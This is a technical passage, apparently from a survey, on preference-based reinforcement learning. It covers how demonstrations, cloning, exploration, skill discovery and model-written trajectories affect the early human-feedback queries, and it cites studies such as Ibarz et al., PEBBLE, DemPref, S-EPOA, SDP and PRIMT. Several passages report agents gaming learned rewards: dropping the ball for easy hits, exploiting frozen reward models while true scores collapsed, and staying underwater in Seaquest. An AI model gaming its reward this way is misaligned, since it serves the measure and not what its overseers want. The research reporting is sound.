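The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but their answers suggest that they also tried to steer the agent. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned this preference, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

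Annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Although the game depends on exploration, this preference created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour. Demonstrations guided exploration more consistently, because they show the whole route instead of rewarding one step of it.

In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, human answers didn't capture fine distinctions such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Even so, the learned reward matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

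These results show that people's answers can improve a cloned policy. They don't show whether cloning made the queries easier to answer, because none of the experiments combined human answers with a random start. Ibarz and colleagues also don't report how often the contractors chose "equal" or declined to compare two clips.

Like Christiano and colleagues, the researchers found that queries have to continue during training. They took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents found behaviour that earned high predicted rewards while their true scores collapsed. In normal training, the teacher can mark such behaviour as bad once it appears in the clips.

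### Poor demonstrators and poor recordings

In Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points, while agents without demonstrations reached about 1,600. The margin loss kept pulling agents trained with demonstrations back towards the expert's weaker play. Phasing out this loss raised their scores in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A researcher therefore has to judge whether the agent is likely to outperform its demonstrator, which is hard to know in advance for a task with no score.

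The automatic labels can cause a similar problem. A strong Breakout player sends the ball through a gap at the side of the wall, so it bounces behind the bricks. The expert never did this, and labels that always favoured the expert's clips lowered the agent's score.

Good demonstrations can't make up for a badly specified task either. In Seaquest the expert averaged over 74,000 points, but no agent learned to bring its submarine back to the surface. The agent experienced successive games as one continuous game, with a small penalty each time one ended and the next began. It gained more reward by staying underwater and shooting for longer than it lost to the penalty.

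Cloning can also fail when the recordings differ slightly from what the agent sees. Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that covering up the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings and in the agent's view reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations. Adding noise and extra regularisation to make the agent more robust hurt performance significantly.

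People who can do a task may still not demonstrate the behaviour they want from the agent. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites research which found that people don't want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they themselves do.

One way to use poor demonstrations is to compare them instead of copying them. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) took 12 recordings per game from a partly trained agent, ranked them by score and fitted a reward model to the ranking. They then trained a new policy on that reward. It beat the best recording in seven of eight games. In Q\*bert it averaged over 32,000 points, while the best recording scored 800. By Brown and colleagues' count, the agents of Ibarz and colleagues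 beat their best demonstration in only three of nine games, though those demonstrations were on average 38 times better than the recordings Brown and colleagues used.

The researchers also asked crowd workers to rank the recordings. Workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two recordings side by side, and chose the better one or "Not Sure". Each pair got six answers, and the researchers kept the majority choice. The majority agreed with the true score on 88% of pairs in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro, where the resulting agent scored almost nothing. Agents trained on these rankings beat the best recording in five of the eight games. People can therefore rank some fairly poor play if it differs enough in quality.

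This approach has trouble with games that are hard to explore. Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices, again ranked by score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best novice scored 2,600 points, but the agent scored zero. Their method doesn't use the recorded actions, so it can't clone them, and the policy had to find the route by itself. The reward model may also have contributed to the failure, so this comparison doesn't show how much the lack of cloning mattered.

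### Using demonstrations to estimate the reward

DemPref, by Palan and colleagues, uses demonstrations to form a first estimate of what the person wants, then refines the estimate with preference queries. It doesn't clone anything either, and it trains the policy only after the queries are finished.

DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen. For a robot arm reaching towards a target, the features are its distance from the target, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. Write $\Phi(\xi)$ for the feature totals of a movement $\xi$ and $\omega$ for the unknown weights, so that the reward is $\omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. At first, all weights within a fixed range are equally plausible. After demonstrations $\xi_1^D, \dots, \xi_L^D$, the plausibility of each set of weights becomes

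$$b^0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Phi(\xi_i^D)\Big)$$

$\beta^D$ expresses how much to trust the demonstrator. At zero, the demonstrations have no effect. At 0.02, a demonstration that scores 50 points higher under one set of weights than under another makes the first set 2.7 times as plausible, relative to the second, as it was before.

For each query, an optimiser constructs two new movements so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. This avoids the aimless clips that an untrained policy would produce. The demonstration affects the queries indirectly, by helping to determine which weights are still plausible and so which ones the optimiser concentrates on.

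In simulations, one demonstration and 10 queries gave as good an estimate as 30 queries without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with the robot arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in Lunar Lander and, early on, in the driving task. With the arm, three were worse than one but better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and several imprecise ones made the method too confident in the wrong weights.

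A variant shows the demonstration in the query alongside the two new movements. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked one replaces the demonstration in the next query. This guarantees that each query contains at least one reasonable movement. In simulation, the variant helped most when the demonstration was poor.

Palan and colleagues then tested the version without this addition with 15 people and a real robot arm with seven joints. Each participant trained the robot in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations by keyboard, and the software estimated the reward from those alone (inverse reinforcement learning). In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 queries. They then watched both trained versions of the robot reach for the target in a new layout.

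Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both). Many had struggled with the keyboard controls. With demonstrations alone, the software often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, and in many cases the arm didn't try to reach the target.

However, participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Each query took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 queries meant around 11 minutes of waiting. One person also found the queries hard to understand. The study shows that people got better results when they added queries to a demonstration, but the evidence that a demonstration improves the queries comes only from simulated users, because no participant trained a robot with queries alone.

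### Easier queries after a demonstration

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, traced some of the confusing queries to the way DemPref chose them. Let $\bar p$ be the chance, averaged over the plausible weights, that the person picks the first movement. The original method looks for the pair with the highest value of

$$1 - \bar p^{\,2} - (1-\bar p)^2$$

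This measure is highest, at 0.5, when the two answers are equally likely. Two identical movements therefore score 0.5, although the software can't learn anything from the answer. A useful pair, where half the plausible weights clearly favour one movement and half clearly favour the other, also scores 0.5. Information gain, which also accounts for the person's own uncertainty, is 0 bits for the identical pair and 1 bit for the useful one.

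The researchers compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people on the real arm. In each task, participants answered 15 queries from each rule in mixed order. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer information-gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart. This is direct evidence that changing how the software chooses queries can make them easier for real people, but the comparison didn't test the effect of starting from a demonstration.

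Bıyık and colleagues also proved that, under their model of how people demonstrate, collecting demonstrations before the queries yields at least as much information as collecting them after. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but it can help choose only later queries. In simulations the advantage was consistent but small.

Their method can also stop asking queries when even the best remaining one would provide too little information to justify what it requires, such as the person's time. All of this relies on a short list of features that a designer supplies. DemPref would need something different for Atari, where the reward model has to work from pixels.

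### How much a good demonstrator can save

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) gives the first mathematical analysis of cloning followed by preference queries. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, clones the demonstrations and then compares only policies that behave similarly enough to the clone. The permitted difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations.

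The analysis bounds the regret $R_T$, which is how far the policies shown in $T$ queries fall short of the best policy in total. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, with high probability

$$R_T \lesssim \sqrt{T \log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the expert's behaviour. With 100 queries, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 cuts the first term to a fifth and the second to a tenth.

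The proof assumes that the expert's policy is the best available, so it doesn't cover cases like Enduro, where the agent should end up playing differently from the expert. In four simulated tasks with simulated feedback, BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or preference learning alone. Lower-quality demonstrations helped less, and a limit that was too tight could exclude the best policy.

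Staying close to the clone could also make queries harder for people to answer. According to the proof, the average features of any two permitted policies differ by at most $4\sqrt2\,B/\sqrt n$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the features and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If the features and weights both have a maximum size of 1, the average scores of two policies differ by at most 0.57 with 100 demonstrations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing typical behaviour from each would then pick the better policy at most 64% of the time, or 51% with 10,000 demonstrations. Regret stays low because the worse policy scores almost as well, but the queries are close to ties. Individual clips vary more than averages do, so some pairs would still be clear, though only a test with people could show how many.

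## Starting without demonstrations

Cloning needs recordings of somebody doing the task. Without them, an agent can still explore alone before anyone compares clips of its behaviour. Lee and colleagues built PEBBLE this way because good demonstrations are often hard to obtain. The agent first earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited before, and a teacher then answers preference queries about the resulting behaviour.

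### A reward for unfamiliar states

A state is a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings, such as the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent stores every state it visits in a memory called the replay buffer. While it explores, its reward for reaching state $s_t$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer. Suppose a single number describes the state, the buffer holds 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, and $k$ is 2.

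| State | Distances to the others, nearest first | Second-nearest distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1.9 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1.8 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 2 | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2 | 1.8 | 0.59 |

The agent gets the most reward by going back towards 2. If it then also visits 1.9 and 2.1, the second-nearest state to 2 is only 0.1 away. The reward at 2 drops to −2.30, so the agent has to go somewhere else to keep getting high rewards.

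The logarithm comes from entropy, which here measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over the possible states. Entropy is the average of $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. If the $k$-th nearest of $N$ stored states lies at distance $d$, about $k$ of the $N$ visits fall inside a ball of radius $d$. For states made of $q$ numbers, the ball's volume is $c\,d^q$ for some constant $c$, so

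$$p(s) \approx \frac{k}{N c\, d^q}, \qquad -\log p(s) \approx q \log d + \log \frac{Nc}{k}$$

The last term is the same for every state, so a larger average log distance means a higher estimated entropy.

PEBBLE explores for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes in the walking tasks. This phase uses no human input, and its reward is unrelated to the task.

### Scoring old experience again

After the exploration phase, the usual loop begins. In the walking tasks, the teacher answers a batch of queries every 20,000 steps. With a budget of 1,400 queries, each batch contains 140 queries for two of the robots and 70 for the third. The first batch shows behaviour from the exploration phase, and it supplies 5% or 10% of all the answers, depending on the robot.

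PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can reuse old experience many times. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn mainly from the current policy's recent behaviour and need far more steps. However, the rewards stored with old experience can become outdated. If an early reward model gave a crawling movement 0.6, and the model gives it 0.1 after more answers, the policy would go on learning from the 0.6. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

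The exploration phase supplies varied clips for the first queries. The recalculation also includes its steps, so the policy can learn from them as soon as the reward model can score them. This second benefit doesn't depend on how easily people can judge the clips.

### Results with a scripted teacher

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots (Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped), with ten runs each. With 1,400 scripted answers, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained directly on the true reward. They also rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer learning algorithm, PPO, and called it Preference PPO. Even with 2,100 answers, it did worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

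PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 queries. At five seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person about 69 hours.

Two further experiments help separate the effects of the method's parts. On Quadruped, recalculating the rewards significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase made learning faster and the final result better. The researchers also added the exploration phase to Preference PPO, which can't reuse the stored experience, so any gain there has to come from the better starting policy and the clips it produces. They report an improvement on Quadruped and Walker, but not on Cheetah.

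Lee and colleagues say the gains arose because varied clips let the teacher shape a better reward. But their teacher was scripted, so these results show that coverage helps but don't show whether the clips became easier for people to judge.

Exploration is still a common first step. In 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues used it for every method in the online experiments in *STAR*, with much smaller budgets of 100 to 4,000 scripted answers per task. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE reached 70% of SAC's score and STAR reached 88%. On three robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE reached 36% and STAR reached 100%. After exploration, STAR keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident and holds the policy closer to actions the agent has already tried. When there are few answers, performance therefore depends a good deal on what happens after the first queries.

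### Fifty queries for a backflip

The human teachers in the PEBBLE experiments were the authors themselves. They watched one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour.

| Robot | Behaviour | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Swinging the pole | 50 |
| Hopper | Backflip | 50 |
| Quadruped | Waving a front leg | 200 |
| Walker | Walking on both legs | 200 |

Christiano and colleagues needed 900 answers for their backflip. The exploration phase may account for some of the difference, but PEBBLE also learns much more from each stored step, and the teachers knew exactly how the algorithm worked and what kind of answer would help it. Lee and colleagues ran no human trial without the exploration phase, so we can't tell how many answers that phase saved.

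Human feedback had a different benefit in Walker. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, and the human answers corrected this gait.

These trials show that experts can judge enough of PEBBLE's clips to teach a new behaviour, but not how hard the first pairs were to judge or how well a newcomer would do. Hejna and Sadigh's users did find PEBBLE's queries harder to answer than queries from an agent with a pretrained reward model.

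### Varied movement can look alike

PEBBLE's exploration reward depends on differences between states, but people compare clips, so an agent can earn a high exploration reward and still produce clips that are hard to compare.

A new state may be irrelevant to the task. If novelty is measured by the distance between states, and the state includes both the robot's joints and the position of a door, an unusual elbow angle adds as much to that distance as an equal change in the door's position. The arm can reach thousands of new states by waving, and the clips people judge may never show the door moving.

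The clips may also resemble each other. *S-EPOA* points out that agents trained for state entropy often fail to produce clearly distinct behaviours. For example, an agent that divides its time equally among the four corners of a room has a position entropy of 2 bits, whether it wanders from corner to corner or has four separate behaviours that each keep it in one corner. Any two clips of the wandering look much the same, but clips of two different behaviours are easy to tell apart.

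Skill discovery trains an agent to develop such habits. The policy receives an extra input $z$, the skill, and should behave differently for each value of $z$. The quantity to maximise is the mutual information between states and skills:

$$I(s;z) = H(s) - H(s \mid z)$$

The first term is the entropy that PEBBLE increases, and the second is the entropy that remains within a single skill. The wandering agent scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits, and the agent with four habits scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

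At each step, the agent earns

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

where $q$ is a network's estimate of how often the current skill leads to this state, and $p$ is how often the agent reaches it overall. The agent does well by reaching states that are typical of its current skill and rare otherwise. In the room, standing in the right corner earns $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac14 = 2$ bits per step, while wandering earns nothing.

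Even distinct skills don't guarantee distinct pairs, because the software still has to choose which clips to compare. PEBBLE and similar methods often choose pairs on which several reward models disagree. *S-EPOA* proves that this rule favours pairs with nearly equal rewards if the models' errors are independent and equally large.

Suppose one reward model overestimates the first clip's advantage over the second by 1, and another underestimates it by 1. If the clips are equally good, the models predict a 73% and a 27% chance that the person prefers the first, a large disagreement. If the first clip is better by 4, they predict 99% and 95%. Because the models nearly agree, the software passes over the pair, even though a person could have judged it at a glance.

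S-EPOA therefore scores each pair by

$$I(\sigma^0,\sigma^1) = \big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\big(1 + \text{Var}(P)\big)$$

Here $R(z)$ estimates the total reward that skill $z$ earns, and $\text{Var}(P)$ measures the disagreement between the reward models. The software scales the difference in $R$ and the disagreement to between 0 and 1. A pair with the maximum disagreement of 1 and a difference in $R$ of 0.1 scores 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. A pair with a disagreement of 0.5 and a difference in $R$ of 0.8 scores 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7, so the software shows the second pair.

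This formula probably does little for the first batch, because the estimates $R(z)$ come from the learned reward model, which hasn't been trained on any answers yet. The differences between clips in that batch have to come from the skills themselves.

### Tests of distinguishable pairs

Most of the experiments in *S-EPOA* used a scripted teacher that sometimes guesses. It compares the total rewards of the two episodes that the clips come from, and answers at random if they differ by less than a set fraction of the agent's recent average. With that fraction at 30%, the share of pairs on which the teacher didn't have to guess was as follows:

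| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% |

The selection rule helped a lot on the first two tasks but hardly at all on the four-legged robot. As in B-Pref, the threshold shrinks when the agent performs badly, so this teacher's responses to the first queries are a poor indication of how people would respond.

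On the Quadruped running task, pretraining the skills significantly improved the results with either way of choosing pairs, and S-EPOA's selection rule improved them further. S-EPOA also uses a data-augmentation technique from an earlier method, SURF, and did noticeably worse without it. In an experiment that varied the number of queries, S-EPOA scored 444 and SURF scored 404 with 500 queries, but scores varied so much between runs that this difference could be chance.

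S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods from a perfect teacher that never guesses. The researchers again credit this to more distinguishable pairs. With a perfect teacher, though, at least part of the advantage must come from something else, most likely wider coverage.

The researchers also asked people to label pairs from S-EPOA, PEBBLE and two other methods on the same four tasks. People gave 60 answers per method and task, 20 in each of three runs, and their answers agreed with the true reward more often on S-EPOA's pairs. This is evidence that the whole method produces pairs people judge more accurately, though 60 answers are only enough to measure an agreement rate to within about 12 percentage points. The test also used the skills and the selection rule together, so it can't show how much a better start contributed.

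### Using bad behaviour as an example of what is bad

An untrained agent can produce unlimited poor behaviour with almost no effort. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) uses this behaviour in a method called SDP. SDP takes 50,000 steps from a random policy and labels each one with the lowest possible reward, such as zero, without anyone having to watch them.

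The reward model first trains to predict this lowest reward for all the poor steps. The labelled steps then go into the agent's replay buffer, and the agent acts and learns for a while before people answer any queries. Its policy changes because the buffer is full of steps with the lowest reward. The software draws query clips only from the new behaviour, so people don't start by judging random movement that the reward model has already learned to score low. Muslimani and Taylor confirmed that the agent visited different states after this phase.

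Some of the labels are wrong, because a random policy occasionally does something useful. The researchers found that the resulting bias was small, and the extra data makes the model's estimates less erratic. The method would presumably work less well in easy tasks, where random behaviour often succeeds.

SDP adds to exploration instead of replacing it. The researchers combined it with PEBBLE and three methods derived from PEBBLE on nine simulated tasks, with a scripted teacher. In 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, SDP significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning, and it never made either significantly worse. With two measures per combination and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such improvements.

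Poor data from a related task worked about as well. For a robot learning to walk, for example, the researchers used steps from a half-trained policy for standing. They tested the two halves of SDP separately in a version where the teacher gave numerical ratings. Only pretraining the reward model or only seeding the agent's memory did worse than doing both.

### Sixteen people and a swinging pole

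Muslimani and Taylor also surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, leaving out work on language models and pure theory. Fewer than half tested their algorithm with anyone but the authors. Of those that did, only 41% included non-experts.

Their own study had 16 participants. Seven answered 40 queries to teach a pendulum to swing up and balance, and 12 answered 48 to teach a cart to do the same with a pole. Three did both tasks. Everyone taught one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE alone. They watched two-second clips as often as they liked, then chose one or called them equal.

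The instructions told participants how to rank failures. If the agent did badly in both clips, they should still prefer the one where the pole swung higher. Spinning in full circles usually counted as worse than hardly moving. On the cart task, balancing and then falling counted as better than hardly moving. Participants also saw examples of success and failure and did a practice round.

On both tasks, SDP did significantly better on final score or learning speed than PEBBLE, which already included exploration. This is the best evidence so far that changing the agent's starting behaviour helps when real people answer the queries.

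The study still doesn't show that people found SDP's first pairs easier to judge, because it measured how well the agents learned, and SDP changes the reward model as well as the clips. PEBBLE also received the same random steps without labels, apparently as part of the pool that queries came from, which may have made its early pairs duller than usual. 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. The researchers found no significant difference between people with and without a computing background, but only three participants had none.

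### Pretraining the eyes

Other methods pretrain part of a network and leave the starting behaviour almost unchanged. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for an agent in Minecraft in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. A trainer watched the agent live and pressed a button to rate its behaviour as good or bad, so there were no pairs to compare.

The researchers collected 10,000 images with a random policy and trained an autoencoder on them. One half of this network compresses an image of about 21,000 numbers into 100, and the other half is trained to reconstruct the image from those 100. The researchers then used the first half as the start of the policy and kept its weights fixed, so human feedback only had to train the two small layers after it.

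The agent learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room, from fewer than 100 signals per run and in 10 to 15 minutes. Two of the authors trained it. An older algorithm, COACH, used the same pretrained encoder with a simpler layer behind it and failed to learn either task reliably, so a good encoder was not enough by itself.

Arumugam and colleagues took separate steps to make their agent's behaviour easier to follow. The agent's policy gives each action a probability, and an agent normally picks actions at random according to those probabilities. This produced erratic turns and steps that a trainer found hard to judge, so the researchers made the agent always take the most probable action. They also kept the probabilities close together, so that a few signals were enough to change the agent's behaviour in a way the trainer could see. They accepted a mismatch with the theory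 behind their learning rule to get behaviour that a person could interpret.

Having the agent repeat each movement for a second could also help with preference queries. Its behaviour would probably be easier to describe and compare than if it changed direction at every step. This would be easy to try in a pilot.

### A flat starting reward

Verma and Kambhampati initialised the reward model. With random weights, the model predicts arbitrary peaks and dips in reward across the states, and an agent trained on these predictions heads for the nearest peak. The researchers argue that many early pairs then show nearly identical behaviour, which makes comparing them take more mental effort.

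Their remedy uses the states that PEBBLE has already collected while exploring. Before the first query, the reward model trains once to predict the same value for all of them:

$$\mathcal L_P = \sum_{\tau_j}\sum_{s_i \in \tau_j} \lVert \hat r(s_i) - \epsilon \rVert$$

Here $\tau_j$ are the recorded trajectories and $\epsilon$ is any nonzero constant, such as 0.4. The agent then has no reason to favour one familiar place over another until the teacher expresses a preference.

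This is nearly the same calculation as the first half of SDP, but with a different aim. SDP marks the old behaviour as bad so that the agent moves away from it, while a flat reward removes accidental preferences without marking anything as bad. Preference queries can't distinguish the two constants because they don't determine the reward's zero point. The choice of constant matters for states outside the collected data, where the network may predict rewards above or below it.

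Verma and Kambhampati tested the method in two small grid worlds, where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The method scored better than the standard ways of setting initial weights, and on the smaller grid its results varied less between runs than those of most standard methods. A program, rather than people, answered all the queries by measuring the distance to the goal, so the claim about mental effort is plausible but untested in these experiments.

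### The case for exploring first

A mathematical argument also supports exploring before asking. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) analysed REGIME, an algorithm that finishes exploring before a person answers any queries. The agent first learns how the environment responds to its actions. The software then chooses pairs of policies to compare, runs them, and collects all the human answers at once. Finally, it fits a reward to the answers and computes a policy.

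REGIME assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Write $\phi(\pi)$ for the feature totals that policy $\pi$ produces on average. For each new query, the software looks for the two policies with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\big(\phi(\pi^0)-\phi(\pi^1)\big)^{\!\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \big(\phi(\pi^0)-\phi(\pi^1)\big)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records which differences earlier pairs have covered. For example, if the two features are speed and height and $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix, a pair that differs by 1 in speed raises the entry for speed from 1 to 2. Another such pair now scores 0.71, while a pair that differs by 1 in height scores 1, so the software selects the height pair next. None of this requires a reward, and the same recordings can be used for several tasks.

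Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, the number of human answers needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is at most about

$$N_{\text{human}} \approx \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. An earlier algorithm, which asked for an answer about every pair of trajectories it collected, had a bound of

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|^2 |\mathcal A|\, d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

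for $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions. REGIME needs about as many trajectories, but no human answers for the part that depends on states and actions. Doubling the number of states makes the agent explore up to four times as much and leaves the person's work unchanged. People have to explain what they want, and the agent can find out by itself how the world works.

The factor $\kappa$ can be large. It is the highest value of $2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}$ over all gaps $x$ that can occur between two total rewards. Raising the largest possible gap from 3 to 6 raises $\kappa$ from 22 to 405 and increases the bound on the number of human answers more than 300-fold. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better option 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so the answers hardly distinguish the two gaps. Very easy pairs show which behaviour is better but little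 about how much better, so a researcher who wants accurate rewards shouldn't ask only easy questions.

Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem by asking about single actions instead of whole trajectories. The person says which of two actions is better in a given situation, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. One action usually changes the outcome much less than a whole trajectory, so the gaps are smaller. But the question may be harder to answer, because the person has to imagine what the best behaviour would be.

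The theory doesn't account for how hard some queries are to answer. It assumes that people always choose and that their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, even when both options show a robot collapsed on the floor. It also relies on features specified in advance. Christiano and colleagues' deep reward model had no such features, and collecting every answer at the start worked poorly for it. PEBBLE follows the theory's advice to explore before asking, but it then keeps asking instead of collecting every answer at the start.

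### Trajectories written by a language model

More recently, researchers have begun using large pretrained models to produce the early behaviour. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have a language model write varied trajectories that attempt the task, and add them to the pool before training begins. Early queries can then include, for example, a recognisable attempt at opening a drawer, even while the agent is still moving randomly.

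The written trajectories needn't be good, because Wang and colleagues use them only as reference points that make a comparison meaningful, and let the teacher decide which trajectory is better. Some earlier methods assumed that a model's version was always better, much as Ibarz and colleagues did with their expert's clips.

In PRIMT the teacher is also a set of models. A language model reads each trajectory as a series of numbers, and a vision-language model, which can interpret images, looks at selected frames. PRIMT queries each model several times, with the two trajectories in random order, and takes the majority answer. A set of weighted rules then combines the two models' answers. It favours the vision-language model when the trajectories look different, and the language model when they differ more in how the movement changes over time. If both models have low confidence, the combined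 answer is "undecided", and the pair gives the reward model no preference to learn from.

PRIMT did better than scripted baselines and other methods that use models as teachers on two walking or running tasks and six robot-arm tasks. The researchers also tried it on a real robot arm. These results reflect the combined effect of the written trajectories, a new kind of teacher, and a second use of the language model, in which it edits good trajectories to show which steps made them good.

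No person answered PRIMT's queries, so we don't know whether written trajectories would make the first pairs easier for people to judge. They probably would if the agent's own clips show no progress, since a rough attempt at a drawer task is easy to prefer to a twitch. But if a person always prefers the written trajectory, the reward model learns little about which of the agent's own movements are better. It would learn more about this from pairs of two written trajectories, or of two clips from a policy that has begun to learn from them.

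## Starting robots and simulated assistants from recorded human behaviour

PRIMT used a language model to write rough attempts at a task, but for many everyday tasks people can record real attempts. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained an agent to imitate years of recorded human play in a simulated house, then improved it with human judgements.

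### An agent that follows requests

The game is set in a 3D house with randomly arranged rooms, furniture and toys. One player, the setter, types a question or a request, such as to put the orange duck on a bedroom shelf. The other player, the solver, moves objects or types an answer. The researchers couldn't write a program to score the solver, because people can phrase and fulfil requests in so many ways, and words such as "near" are ambiguous.

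*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes about 310,000 recorded five-minute episodes, or 2.94 years of play, in which one person (the setter) gave instructions to another (the solver). The episodes include nearly 780,000 different instructions. Many setters worked from prompts, such as asking the solver to count something, so that the recordings would cover a wide range of skills. A network was then trained by behavioural cloning to reproduce the solver's movements and words. Also training it to tell whether an image and a piece of text came from the same episode improved its performance.

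The cloned agent was already fairly capable. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reports that people judged it successful more than 70% of the time in live tests, which was 75% of the success rate of human solvers.

The team chose not to start from random behaviour because a random agent would need far more human feedback than people could realistically give, and because people are more willing to keep playing with an agent that shows some competence. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) adds that without cloning, agents "just move randomly and speak nonsense", which makes them hard to interact with and even harder to give feedback to. The setter also takes part in the episode, and can hardly build on a first request if the solver ignores it. The researchers report no run with a random start, so this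 is a plausible judgement rather than an experimental result.

### Comparing moments within one episode

After cloning, people played as setters with the agent as solver. Raters later watched some of the recordings from the agent's viewpoint and clicked on moments of progress, such as picking up the duck, or error, such as wandering into the wrong room. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Some of these episodes showed two people playing, and in others a second person took over whenever the agent failed.

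The raters didn't compare whole episodes, because episodes with different rooms, requests and conversations have too little in common. Repeating the same request from the same starting point would help, but this is hard to do outside a simulator, and long interactions diverge anyway.

Instead, the software turned the marks into comparisons between moments of one episode. The reward model takes in everything up to time $t$ and outputs a score $U_t$. For an earlier moment $t_1$ and a later moment $t_2$, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the later one is

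$$\hat P[t_2 \succ t_1] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to two moments instead of two segments. If all the marks between the moments are for progress, the later moment counts as better. If they are all for errors, the earlier one does. Suppose a rater marks the agent picking up the duck at 40 seconds, dropping it at 55 and picking it up again at 70:

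| Moments | Marks in between | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s and 50 s | One for progress | 50 s is better |
| 45 s and 60 s | One for an error | 45 s is better |
| 30 s and 60 s | One of each | Skipped |
| 10 s and 30 s | None | Both should score about the same |

A single click therefore supplies comparisons between many pairs of moments.

While the agent trains, its reward at each step is the change in the score:

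$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

If picking up the duck raises the score from 1 to 3, the agent earns a reward of 2, and it loses 2 if dropping the duck brings the score back to 1. The rewards for a whole episode add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck.

### Reusing the cloned weights

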